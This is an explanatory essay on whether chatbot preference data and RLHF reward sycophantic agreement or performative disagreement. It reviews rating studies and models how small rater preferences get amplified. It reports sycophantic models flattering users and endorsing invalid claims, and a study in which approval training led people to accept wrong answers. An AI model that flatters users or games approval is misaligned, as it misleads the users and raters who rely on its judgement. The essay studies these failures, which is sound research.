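Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied a chatbot that disagreed openly but respectfully. They created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement and point out flawed reasoning, in a tone that was "direct and respectful, not combative". A baseline version had no special instructions, and two sycophantic versions were told to agree with users, one more strongly than the other.

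In the first study, 200 people each talked with one of the four versions about social media moderation, the four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The objective version scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. After statistical adjustments, the gaps were 0.64 points for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust.

The largest gap was in ratings of whether the chatbot had treated the participant's viewpoint respectfully. The objective version scored 0.78 points lower than the baseline after adjustment, although it was instructed to be respectful. Some people may see disagreement as disrespectful however it is worded. If so, raters who mark down rude replies could also penalise disagreement.

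The objective version's tone may also have lowered its ratings. Its instructions were to skip unnecessary praise, be brief and avoid softening its corrections too much, so it was probably curter than the baseline as well as more critical. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of disagreement and tone. Their study is good evidence that people mark down a frank and fairly plain-spoken assistant, but it doesn't show that they would mark down a warmer one as much.

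People trusted the objective version less even though it was more accurate in a separate test. In that test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions. By the end, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. But the people who rated the chatbots never saw this test, and their own topics had no correct answer, so they couldn't have known that the objective version was more reliable. We shouldn't conclude that they knowingly preferred a less accurate assistant.

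The sycophantic versions scored no better than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust either, perhaps because the baseline already agreed with users often. On one test of opinions, the baseline matched the user's view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version. A neutral score would be 50%.

In a second study, 198 people wrote emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the baseline. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly, so the study found no improvement from blunter feedback that might have justified accepting lower ratings.

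### Opinions and checkable facts

An earlier experiment found that people trusted a sycophantic model less. In a study reported in 2024, María Victoria Carro gave 100 people three factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and half used a version that agreed with whatever answer they suggested. Everyone had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could ignore it on the others. Of the 50 people given ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answer every time, compared with 29 of the 50 given the sycophantic version. Trust in AI, measured by a questionnaire, also fell slightly after people used the sycophantic version and rose after they used the ordinary one.

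Carro's questions had correct answers, which is the most obvious difference from the later experiments. People can look up whether a chatbot was wrong about Napoleon, but not whether it was wrong to support a four-day week. Carro told half of each group the correct answers as they went along, so they could catch the chatbot's mistakes.

But catching mistakes can't be the whole explanation. Of the 29 people who kept following the sycophantic version, 16 never saw the correct answers. Fifteen of those 16 still said its responses weren't reliable or accurate, and 12 attributed this to its tendency to agree with them.

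Bayes' rule suggests why agreement might look worse on a factual question. In the earlier example, flatterers agreed with 95% of what users proposed, and one agreement lowered the probability that an adviser was sincere from 50% to 39%. Now suppose that the user guesses the month of Napoleon's death at random, and that a sincere adviser knows the answer. The sincere adviser will agree only when the guess happens to be right, which is one time in twelve:

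P(sincere, given agreement) = (1/12 × 0.50) / (1/12 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.50) ≈ 0.08

One agreement now lowers the probability of sincerity to 8%. Users who know they're guessing should be very suspicious of a chatbot that confirms their guess. If users knew enough to guess right half the time, the probability would fall only to 34%. People who feel sure of their opinion on gun control will expect any honest adviser to share it, so agreement gives them little reason for suspicion.

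The sycophancy in Carro's experiment was also highly exaggerated, as she notes, which made it unusually easy to spot. Many participants blamed it on the unusual version of the chatbot or on the instructions they had entered. Her participants were therefore judging something more like a faulty tool than a polite assistant.

The soup plan involves both kinds of question. Whether people will want the soup is largely a matter of opinion, but the $2 loss is a fact anyone can check. A user who calculates the loss may react like Carro's participants and lose trust in the assistant that said the numbers looked solid. A user who sees the plan as a personal vision may react more like the people who discussed politics and decide that the critical assistant is biased.

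*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) gives another reason not to assume that people always want agreement. The experiment had 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, some with objective answers and some without. The AI adviser flattered people and gave more arguments for what they were already inclined to do. Yet its advice, on average, moved them away from their initial leanings because it was still informative. More sycophantic versions weakened this effect, but participants didn't prefer them. Perhaps people care more about good advice when they have a decision to make than when they're only discussing their views, although the experiment wasn't designed to compare the two.

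### What people say they want

Most people say they want an honest assistant. In Julia Sepúlveda Coelho and Scott Hale's international survey of what people expect from AI, participants mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value, according to Naveed and Fain. But Naveed and Fain's own participants gave lower ratings to the version that put accuracy first.

In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. This is fairly close to what raters do in preference training, except that raters usually compare single replies. Participants chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

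Participants who picked the sycophantic chatbot as their favourite tended to say it stood out because it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. So some people do take disagreement as a sign of objectivity, and that may be why they chose that chatbot, but they were outnumbered in this study.

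*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment from October 2026 in which Braden Hall and William Hart found a similar split. Their 438 participants each discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more detailed messages. The default model had much the same effect as the validating one.

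If raters react like these participants, the chatbot they choose will depend on whether a developer asks which one they would use again or which one taught them more, and neither question is about sincerity.

Two things could explain the gap between what people say and what they choose. They may value truth less than comfort, as the reasons in Ibrahim and colleagues' study suggest. Or they may want the truth and believe they're getting it from the chatbot that agrees with them, as the ratings of bias and integrity suggest. Each is probably true of some people. In the second case, telling raters to reward honesty won't help much, because they think they already do.

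Telling people about the sycophancy may not help much either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a personal dispute. Some saw no label, some saw a label saying only that the chatbot was AI, and others saw a warning that it was sycophantic, either alone or with a statement that sycophancy can be harmful. The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass similarly found in 1997 that praise from a computer made people feel better about their work and the computer, even if they knew that the praise had nothing to do with how well they had done, so people can evidently enjoy praise that they doubt is sincere.

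### Would rudeness change the result?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies both disagreement and rudeness in an AI system and measures how sincere people think it is. The chatbots that disagreed in the studies above were mostly polite or neutral, and studies of rude machines have mostly tested behavior other than disagreement.

For example, *Robots with Attitudes* (2025) compares an agreeable chatbot personality with a snarky one. In a preliminary study, participants read a conversation in which a chatbot tried to guess the word someone was thinking of, then judged the chatbot's personality. The agreeable version asked polite questions, while the snarky version made snide remarks and showed little interest in the game. The conversation contained no opinion for the chatbot to contradict, so the study varies only tone.

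Swearing doesn't seem to help a robot much. In a study from *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025), people rated talking robots as warmer and more competent than a silent one, whether or not the talking robots swore. The swearing robot made people more uncomfortable than the others. The study didn't measure whether people found the robots sincere.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) varies content and tone separately. Its search assistant gave information for or against ranked-choice voting, in a neutral or highly flattering tone. The slant of the information strongly affected people's attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect. But the study had no rude version of the assistant, and the slant did not depend on what the user thought of the policy.

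Comments from participants in *Polite But Boring* (2026), a study of chatbot feedback styles, suggest that rudeness could backfire. Some participants called a chatbot that challenged them "snarky", "crass" or "rude". One found it unconvincing and "more like a comedic routine than anything", and another was annoyed by how hard it tried to convey human emotion. People who don't think a chatbot can feel irritated may see its irritation as an act. These few selected remarks show only that some people react this way.

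Consistency may matter more than tone. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), some participants debated a chatbot that took the opposite side. One said it sounded friendly and knowledgeable. Two said it changed its opinions, and one of them found it unreliable because it adopted her view after she questioned it once. Three others called it pushy or rigid. Only a few participants made these comments, but they suggest that an assistant could lose credibility by giving in too easily as well as by refusing to change its position.

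Without an experiment on rude disagreement, we have to infer its effect from two sets of results that suggest different answers. Offensive politicians seemed harder to influence, while chatbots that disagreed politely seemed biased and less trustworthy. Users might find an assistant's curt criticism uncalculated and therefore more sincere than a warm one, or its tone might confirm their suspicion that the assistant is biased. Preference training would tend to reward harshness in the first case and discourage it in the second.

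The experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Participants could read one of the four replies about the $9 soup plan, or about the sound $15 version, either as the plan's author or as an onlooker. They could rate sincerity on the three scales used for AI chatbots in *A funny companion* (2025), which ran from insincere to sincere, artificial to genuine, and performed to heartfelt. They could separately say which reply they preferred.

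But it would need more people than some of the studies above. A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is 16 divided by the square of the effect, measured in standard deviations. If harshness had an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, as offensive wording did in some of the experiments on politicians, researchers would need 16/0.25², or about 256 people for each reply, to detect it reliably. Sun and Wang had about 56 for each version of their chatbot.

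## Does existing preference data reward agreement or pushback?

The people in those experiments mostly liked and trusted a chatbot less when it disagreed with them. Developers, however, train on votes about everyday conversations, in which an assistant might agree about a recipe, correct a date or reject a business plan. Researchers who analysed several large collections of such votes found a weak preference for agreement and a preference for a pleasant tone. They also found one puzzling case in which very angry answers beat neutral ones.

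### Matching the user's beliefs

In an influential 2023 analysis, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the dataset that Anthropic built from its crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. It scored each feature +1 if the first reply had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were equal.

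The researchers then used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted the crowdworkers' choices. It works like the Bradley–Terry formula, except that the difference in reward is now a sum of 23 parts that a person can read:

r_A - r_B = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + ... + w_23 x_23

Here each x is GPT-4's score for one feature, and each w is that feature's weight. The regression was Bayesian, with a prior that pulled each weight toward zero, so a weight ended up far from zero only if the votes supported it. On pairs not used to fit it, the regression predicted the crowdworkers' choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters (roughly 72%).

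Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply was preferred. Truthfulness also improved a reply's chances. In some of the checks, sounding authoritative predicted preference even better than matching the user's beliefs did. Authoritativeness is the closest of the 23 features to curtness, because the instructions given to GPT-4 described authoritative replies as confident, commanding or forceful, perhaps at the expense of nuance.

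All these effects were small. No feature, including politeness and friendliness, changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.24.

The regression can't show whether agreeing with the users was justified. An assistant that approves the soup plan matches the beliefs of the plan's author whether the soup sells for $9 or $15, but the approval is sycophantic only at $9.

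Sharma and colleagues also used 266 common misconceptions to test whether the reward model behind Claude 2 scored corrections above convincing replies that agreed with the user's mistake. In 95% of cases, it scored the agreeable reply above a bare statement that the user was wrong. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable reply higher 45% of the time. The crowdworkers compared the agreeable replies only with explained corrections. They also tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably when the misconception was hard.

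The bare corrections resemble "This doesn't work" without the arithmetic. They did badly, but the comparison was uneven because a person wrote each correction, while the agreeable reply was the best of 4,096 attempts as scored by another reward model. A bare contradiction can therefore lose to polished flattery, but we can't tell from this result how much of the loss came from the contradiction's tone.

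An assertive tone can also hide mistakes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports an experiment that varied how assertive and complex a model's answers were. Annotators preferred the assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their judgement of errors, making answers seem more factual. A rater could therefore choose a curt criticism for its confidence while believing they chose it for its accuracy.

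### Separating deserved agreement from flattery

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta built an AI grader that accounts for deserved agreement by checking whether users are right before it judges how an assistant responds to them.

The grader first labels each claim the user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. "Remote work is more productive" is contested because good evidence exists on both sides, and "My boss yelled at me today" is unverifiable. The grader then rates the reply on a scale from 0 to 6: strong challenge, soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission, implicit validation and explicit validation. Fixed rules combine the two labels to classify a reply as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, or as inappropriate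 pushback if it strongly challenges a valid claim.

"This doesn't work" would score 0 at any soup price, but it would be inappropriate pushback only at $15. The scale measures what a reply says about a claim, not how friendly it is, so "What a great idea!" and "Launch it" would both score 6.

The grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 275 of 299 test examples, or 92%. In all 24 disagreements, it flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority did not, so it probably overcounts it. On another 99 examples, it correctly classified replies as agreeing too much, pushing back too much or doing neither 89% of the time.

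Other AI graders often disagreed with it, though. When two graders judged which of two replies was more validating, with ties allowed, they agreed only 54% to 61% of the time. But all three graders found the same overall direction in every dataset, so the averages are more trustworthy than the individual labels. Random grading errors would also tend to make raters' preferences look weaker than they are.

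### A weak preference for agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to 41,783 conversations in which the user made at least one claim. The conversations came from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, a newer dataset, people in five countries chose one of four replies, and the researchers compared the chosen reply with each of the other three.

| | Winner more validating | Equal | Winner less validating | Gap |
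|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HH-RLHF** | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| **Chatbot Arena** | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| **Community Alignment** | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

The gap is the first column minus the third. In many pairs, the two replies were equally validating, which keeps the gaps small. Without those pairs, the more validating reply won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

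A preference for agreement isn't a problem if users are right. The next table shows the gap for several kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid, about facts** | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| **Valid, about the user's own actions or work** | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| **Contested, about morals or relationships** | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
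| **Invalid, about morals or relationships** | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

HH-RLHF mostly rewards agreement when users deserve it or at least have a reasonable case. On moral questions, however, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement most when the user was wrong. In one of the paper's examples of bad moral agreement, a user whose landlord has ignored black mould for six months wants to open several accounts to destroy his ratings online. A sycophantic reply tells the user that the landlord "made his choices", while a better one sympathises but suggests a single honest review.

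Community Alignment is the only one of the three datasets that slightly favours less validating replies to invalid moral claims. It favours them more clearly when people make unsupported claims about themselves, where the gap is −7.7%. The other two datasets had too few of these claims to compare.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple account that raters generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. That seems right for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, but the results are less reassuring for Chatbot Arena, where the 23-point gap on invalid moral claims is the largest in the table.

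### Pushback against people who are right

The appendix to the same paper comes closest to testing performative disagreement, because it reports how replies that challenged valid claims fared. These replies lost more often than they won in all three datasets, with gaps of −4.1% in Chatbot Arena, −2.5% in HH-RLHF and −0.7% in Community Alignment.

These gaps look tiny mainly because few replies had this fault. Pairs in which exactly one reply had it are more revealing. The table shows the results for such pairs for each of the two faults, as percentages calculated from the paper's figures.

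| How often raters chose the faulty reply | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only one reply agreed inappropriately** | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| **Only one reply pushed back inappropriately** | 41% | 26% | 39% |

An assistant that criticised every plan to look independent would therefore tend to lose votes when the plan was sound. In Chatbot Arena, it would lose about three times out of four.

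Raters may have rejected these replies because they noticed that the criticism was wrong, or because they dislike any contradiction. If they only disliked contradiction, we'd expect agreement with bad claims to gain about as much as pushback against good ones loses. That is roughly what happened in HH-RLHF, where agreement with bad claims raised the win rate to 8 points above 50% and pushback against good ones lowered it to 9 points below. In Chatbot Arena the figures were 5 and 24 points, so voters there seem to have recognised many of the bad criticisms. The comparison is rough, because only a strong challenge counts as inappropriate pushback, while saying nothing about a problem can count as inappropriate agreement.

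Users may find unwarranted criticism of their own claims fairly easy to recognise, but these figures don't show how often it would fool a contractor who hadn't checked the claim.

### How the voting works

Raters in the three datasets made their choices under different conditions. Chatbot Arena's voters are members of the public who ask their own questions and vote on the answers. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to play the part of a user. Community Alignment's annotators contributed to a project on how people's values differ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena voters may just pick the answer they prefer, while Community Alignment's annotators may think more explicitly about values.

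This could explain why the two groups reacted so differently to invalid moral claims. But the conversations also differed, and the replies came from different models. About 37% of the Community Alignment examples included claims people made about themselves, compared with 13% in HH-RLHF and 10% in Chatbot Arena. Language doesn't seem to be the reason, since the overall gap in Community Alignment was just as small in English conversations (+0.7%).

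The effect of high stakes also varied between datasets. In Chatbot Arena, the gap in favour of validating replies rose from 7.8% when little depended on the user's claim to 16.3% when a lot did. In HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5% to 2.9%, and in Community Alignment it stayed close to zero. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that people want reassurance about their own serious problems, but crowdworkers don't need it for serious problems they have made up.

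The gap also varied with how open users seemed to criticism. The grader rated users' openness as low if they were defensive or treated the matter as settled, and high if they invited criticism. In Chatbot Arena, the gap for valid claims was 21.8% when openness was low and 13.4% when it was high. When users with high openness made invalid claims, the gap was −3.5%, so they slightly preferred the less validating answer. In the other two datasets, the gap for invalid claims from users with high openness was still positive, at +6.7% in HH-RLHF and +4.1% in Community Alignment.

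A Chatbot Arena user may therefore reward the assistant for pointing out the loss in the $9 soup plan if they ask what is wrong with it, but probably won't if they announce that they're launching on Monday.

Some of the strongest support for pushback came from Community Alignment's American annotators. When people made contested claims about themselves, the reply annotators chose was less validating than the one they rejected in 34.5% of comparisons and more validating in 20.2%, a gap of −14.2 percentage points. However, these 267 comparisons came from only about 89 choices, each of which produced three. The same annotators favoured more validating replies to false factual claims (+10.1 points), so they didn't reward pushback in general.

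### Politeness, confidence and hedging

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured what replies said about users' claims, so we need other studies to find out about tone. Findeis and colleagues had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read pairs of answers and pick the one that showed more of a given trait, such as confidence or politeness. They compared its picks with people's votes using a score they call strength:

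strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the AI could pick one answer. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far the AI's picks matched the votes beyond chance. It is 1 if they always matched, 0 if they matched as often as coin flips would, and negative if people tended to vote against the trait.

Suppose the AI can identify the more confident answer in 600 of 1,000 pairs, and people voted for that answer 350 times and against it 250 times. The AI's picks match the votes in 58.3% of those 600 pairs, so κ is (0.583 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.17, and strength is 0.17 × 0.6, or 0.10. Subtracting the 250 losses from the 350 wins and dividing by 1,000 gives the same number, so a strength of 0.10 is comparable to a gap of +10% in the earlier tables.

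The table shows the traits most relevant to bluntness in their Chatbot Arena sample.

| The answer... | Strength |
|---|---|
| **is more factually correct** | 0.11 |
| **makes more confident statements** | 0.10 |
| **is more polite** | 0.01 |
| **acknowledges its limitations or uncertainty more** | −0.05 |
| **has a more avoidant tone** | −0.07 |
| **is more concise** | −0.09 |

Arena's voters should favor "This doesn't work" for being confident and not avoidant, but its concision should count against it. Politeness made almost no difference to their votes, so rudeness may not have hurt an answer's chances much, though few of the answers they saw can have been very rude.

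Politeness mattered more in two other datasets. Its strength was 0.14 in MultiPref, which has both expert and non-expert raters, and 0.15 in PRISM, which has about 8,000 conversations, mostly on controversial or value-laden subjects. PRISM's raters also preferred less casual language. An assistant is especially likely to contradict people on controversial subjects, so training on PRISM's votes would encourage it to do so politely.

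MultiPref also shows how expertise affects what raters reward. Two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair. The table gives the traits on which they differed most, apart from bold and italics.

| The answer... | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **is longer** | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| **has more structured formatting** | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
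| **uses more formal language** | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.17 |
| **is more concise** | −0.27 to −0.26 | −0.32 to −0.31 | −0.32 |

All three kinds of rater rewarded the same traits, experts least and the AI model most. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI models may rely more on simple rules of thumb. But less consistent voting by experts would produce the same pattern, because inconsistency weakens every correlation. Experts and non-experts seem to value politeness about equally, since the differences on all the other traits were no larger than about 0.06. Hiring experts would probably reduce the reward for superficial features somewhat but wouldn't remove it.

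The finding that voters like confidence needs some qualification. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) treated votes on Chatbot Arena as consumer choices and estimated how much each feature of an answer adds to its value for users, holding constant its length, formatting and readability and the model that wrote it. He compared assertive answers ("You should do X") and tentative ones ("This might help") with neutral ones.

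Tentative answers lost 0.215 units of value, so they would beat otherwise identical neutral answers about 45% of the time. Assertive answers lost only 0.044 units, for a win rate of about 49%. This can be consistent with the finding of Findeis and colleagues, who asked only which of two answers was more confident. A plain answer counts as more confident than one full of "might" and "perhaps". Together, the two studies suggest that voters dislike hedging more than they like forcefulness. The warm criticism of the soup plan doesn't hedge about the $2 loss, so it should avoid the penalty for tentativeness without being blunt.

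### When angry answers win

Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, published an analysis in which an AI model sorted answers into five tones. "Negative" meant slightly dismissive, mildly critical or frustrated, while "very negative" meant strongly dismissive, clearly critical, angry or sarcastic.

| Match-up | How often the first tone won |
|---|---|
| **Very positive against negative** | 78% |
| **Very positive against neutral** | 64% |
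| **Very negative against negative** | 65% |
| **Very negative against neutral** | 54% |

Cheerful answers did best, and negative answers lost to every other tone. But very negative answers beat both neutral and negative ones. At first glance, this suggests that voters admire an assistant that doesn't hold back.

Arena thinks this is probably because some users ask the chatbot to insult them, for example by writing "Roast me", so an angry or sarcastic answer does what they wanted and a neutral one doesn't. The AI model that sorted the answers was told to ignore the user's messages, so it put requested roasts in the same category as unprovoked insults.

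A fairly small number of roasts could produce the 54%. Suppose 40% of the very negative answers were requested roasts and won 75% of the time, while the rest won only 40%. The overall win rate would be 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 40%, or 54%. Voters would then be penalizing unrequested anger even though angry answers overall won more often than they lost.

Caoui's estimates allow a rough check on whether preference data rewards pushback. His "negative" category covers unfavourable, critical or emotionally intense answers, such as "this is a terrible idea". When he assumed that tastes were the same for every prompt, a negative tone seemed to make no difference (−0.016, with a standard error of 0.045). When he let tastes vary with the prompt, the average effect was clearly negative (−0.337, with a standard error of 0.085). With an effect of that size, a negative answer would beat an otherwise identical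 neutral one about 42% of the time.

We'd expect this result if people welcome negative answers to a few kinds of prompt and dislike them elsewhere, because the two reactions could cancel out in an average. Caoui's model describes prompts with three numerical scores and doesn't identify requests for insults, so the result is consistent with Arena's explanation but doesn't prove it. Only 1% or 2% of the answers were negative, so the estimate is also less certain than you'd expect from the size of the dataset.

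Cheerful answers may also win partly for reasons other than their tone. Caoui found that the share of answers with a positive tone rose from 12% in 2024 to 18% in 2025. Newer models from OpenAI, Google and Meta were more upbeat, and voters tend to prefer newer models anyway. When he held the model constant and accounted for the prompt, a positive tone raised the chance of beating a neutral answer only from 50% to about 51%. His category includes both mildly friendly and enthusiastic answers, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Arena's 64%, but it suggests that tone alone has a smaller effect than the raw win rates imply.

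### Does any dataset reward disagreeableness?

None of these studies used tone-matched pairs. The answers people voted on differed in many ways, and a regression can control only for what researchers measured. For example, "This is a terrible idea" is both harsh and critical, so the penalty Caoui found could come from the tone, the criticism or both. The negative answers may also have been less accurate than others from the same model, which could explain part of the penalty.

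The votes also don't record whether people thought the assistant meant what it said. Arena users who were wrong and open to criticism may have chosen the less validating answer because it seemed honest, or because it helped them fix a mistake. The low win rate of unwarranted pushback doesn't show that it seemed insincere either, because voters might have thought the assistant sincerely believed something false.

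Even so, if raters had a strong general taste for disagreeableness, it should have left some trace, and no dataset clearly shows one except where users asked for disagreeable answers. The best candidate is Chatbot Arena, where very negative answers did well. But mildly negative answers did worst there, and the closest thing to a control for what users had asked found a penalty for negativity. Some datasets favoured less validating answers, but mostly in response to claims that deserved some challenge, and the researchers weren't measuring rudeness.

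Although users on average prefer a neutral tone to a negative one, some may not. Caoui's model also estimates how much tastes vary between users, and its figures imply that about a fifth of them prefer the negative tone. That number is uncertain because the estimate of the variation is imprecise and the model assumes that tastes follow a bell curve, which almost automatically produces some users with each preference. But if such users exist, an assistant that adapted to each person's votes could learn to be harsh with them even though most people's votes discourage it. Chatbot Arena's voters include many researchers, engineers and other early adopters, so the share could be quite different among the general public.

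## Could preference training teach an assistant to disagree for show?

The votes in existing datasets mostly discourage objections to sound claims, so training on them shouldn't produce much performative disagreement. But a developer who collected votes from other people, or about other questions, might find that a small majority favours it, which can be enough for preference training to make it common.

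### How a small majority becomes a habit

Developers usually penalize drift from the original model using the KL divergence, which is zero when both models would give every answer with the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. They multiply it by a number called β. Raising β keeps the assistant closer to the original model but limits how much it can change to gain more reward.

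Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a known result about the ideal solution to this problem. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. (Their own β is the inverse of this one.) If a behaviour adds the same amount, Δr, to the reward of every answer that shows it, and the answers are otherwise alike, its odds change as follows:

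new odds = old odds × exp(Δr / β)

In the earlier example, raters picked the curt criticism over the warm one 54% of the time, which gave curtness a reward advantage of about 0.16. Suppose the original model is curt in 2% of its answers and β is 0.05. Training would then multiply the odds of a curt answer by exp(0.16/0.05), or about 25, raising them from 2:98 to about 50:98. The assistant would be curt about a third of the time, although raters only slightly preferred curtness.

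The same arithmetic suppresses a behaviour that loses votes. The table shows what would happen to a 2% habit under different conditions.

| How often raters pick the behaviour | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **54%** | 4.3% | 9.2% | 33.5% |
| **50%** | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| **46%** | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.08% |

Chatbot Arena voters picked the needlessly critical reply 26% of the time. If training on those votes reached the ideal solution with a β of 0.05, the model would almost never criticise a sound claim.

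A β of 0.05 isn't unusual. Beigi, Shen and colleagues used the same value to train models to resist users' mistakes in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025). But the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and their rewards didn't come from raters' votes.

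### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly and that training has reached the best possible solution. In practice, reward models learn from limited data and developers can stop training early, so the formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

The original model must also show the behaviour occasionally. If it never raised a needless objection, training would have nothing to amplify.

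The assumption that every objection earns the same reward matters most because, as Shapira and colleagues point out, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh many with low ones. Suppose that agreeing with a sound plan earns 0, that 95% of needless objections earn −0.2, and that the other 5% are charming or clever enough to earn 0.3. The average needless objection then earns less than agreement. But with β at 0.05, training would multiply the odds of a needless objection by about 20, because the rare successful ones would become so much more common. A developer who checked only the average reward would expect needless objections to become less common.

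Shapira and colleagues tested the basic mechanism on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeable replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others.

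This is good evidence that a reward gap predicts which way behaviour will move. It also means the reward models gave higher scores to correcting the user on most of the questions. But the users were always wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how the reward models would score an objection to a user who was right.

### Rewarding objections without being fooled by them

Preference training could spread needless objections even if raters usually picked the better reply. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of replies to business plans, and one reply in each pair objects to the plan. In 600 pairs the plan is bad, and raters pick the objection 65% of the time. In the other 400 the plan is sound, and they pick it only 40% of the time. Overall, they pick the objection 390 + 160 = 550 times.

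If the reward model could distinguish sound plans from bad ones, it would learn to reward objections only to the bad ones. Otherwise, it would learn that raters prefer objections 55% of the time, and would reward them whatever the plan. At a β of 0.05, an assistant that had objected to 2% of sound plans would then object to about half of them. No rater in this example took disagreement as a sign of sincerity. They mostly wanted criticism when a plan deserved it, but the reward model learned to favor criticism of any plan.

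Real reward models fall somewhere between the two. In a 2024 experiment, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to check the models' answers to reading and programming problems. The training did not make the models better at the problems, but people accepted incorrect answers more often, by about 24% on the reading task and 18% on the programming task. The models are old now, and the experiment concerned wrong answers rather than needless objections. Still, it shows that training can reward the appearance of good judgement without the judgement itself, which would have to happen for an assistant to learn to disagree for show.

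### Advisers who protect their reputations

In the earlier example, sincere advisers disagreed with 40% of proposals and flatterers with 5%, so one disagreement raised the probability that an adviser was sincere from 50% to 89%. This gives flatterers a reason to disagree more. If they start objecting to 30% of proposals, mostly over trivial points, one disagreement raises the probability only to 57%. A user who can tell trivial objections from serious ones can judge sincerity more accurately. If sincere advisers raise serious objections to 30% of proposals and trivial ones to 10%, while flatterers raise serious objections to 5% and trivial ones to 25%, a serious objection raises the probability of sincerity to 86% and a trivial one lowers it to 29%.

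Most raters learned what flattery looks like from other people, who rarely flatter by disagreeing. Raters may therefore keep trusting disagreement at the 89% level even after training has made it a much less reliable sign of sincerity.

Economists have studied how advisers distort advice to protect their reputations, and not all of their models predict disagreement. In Canice Prendergast's 1993 model, an employee becomes a yes-man when the boss can judge an estimate only against the boss's own opinion. Tying pay more closely to the boss's evaluation makes the employee work harder to find the truth, but also makes the employee's reports conform more to the boss's opinion, so a firm that wants honest reports may prefer weaker incentives. Lowering β in preference training is rather like strengthening the employee's incentives.

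In Stephen Morris's 2001 model of political correctness, a good adviser avoids saying what a biased adviser would say. If users expect assistants to be biased towards praise, an assistant can look unbiased by criticising a plan, even a sound one.

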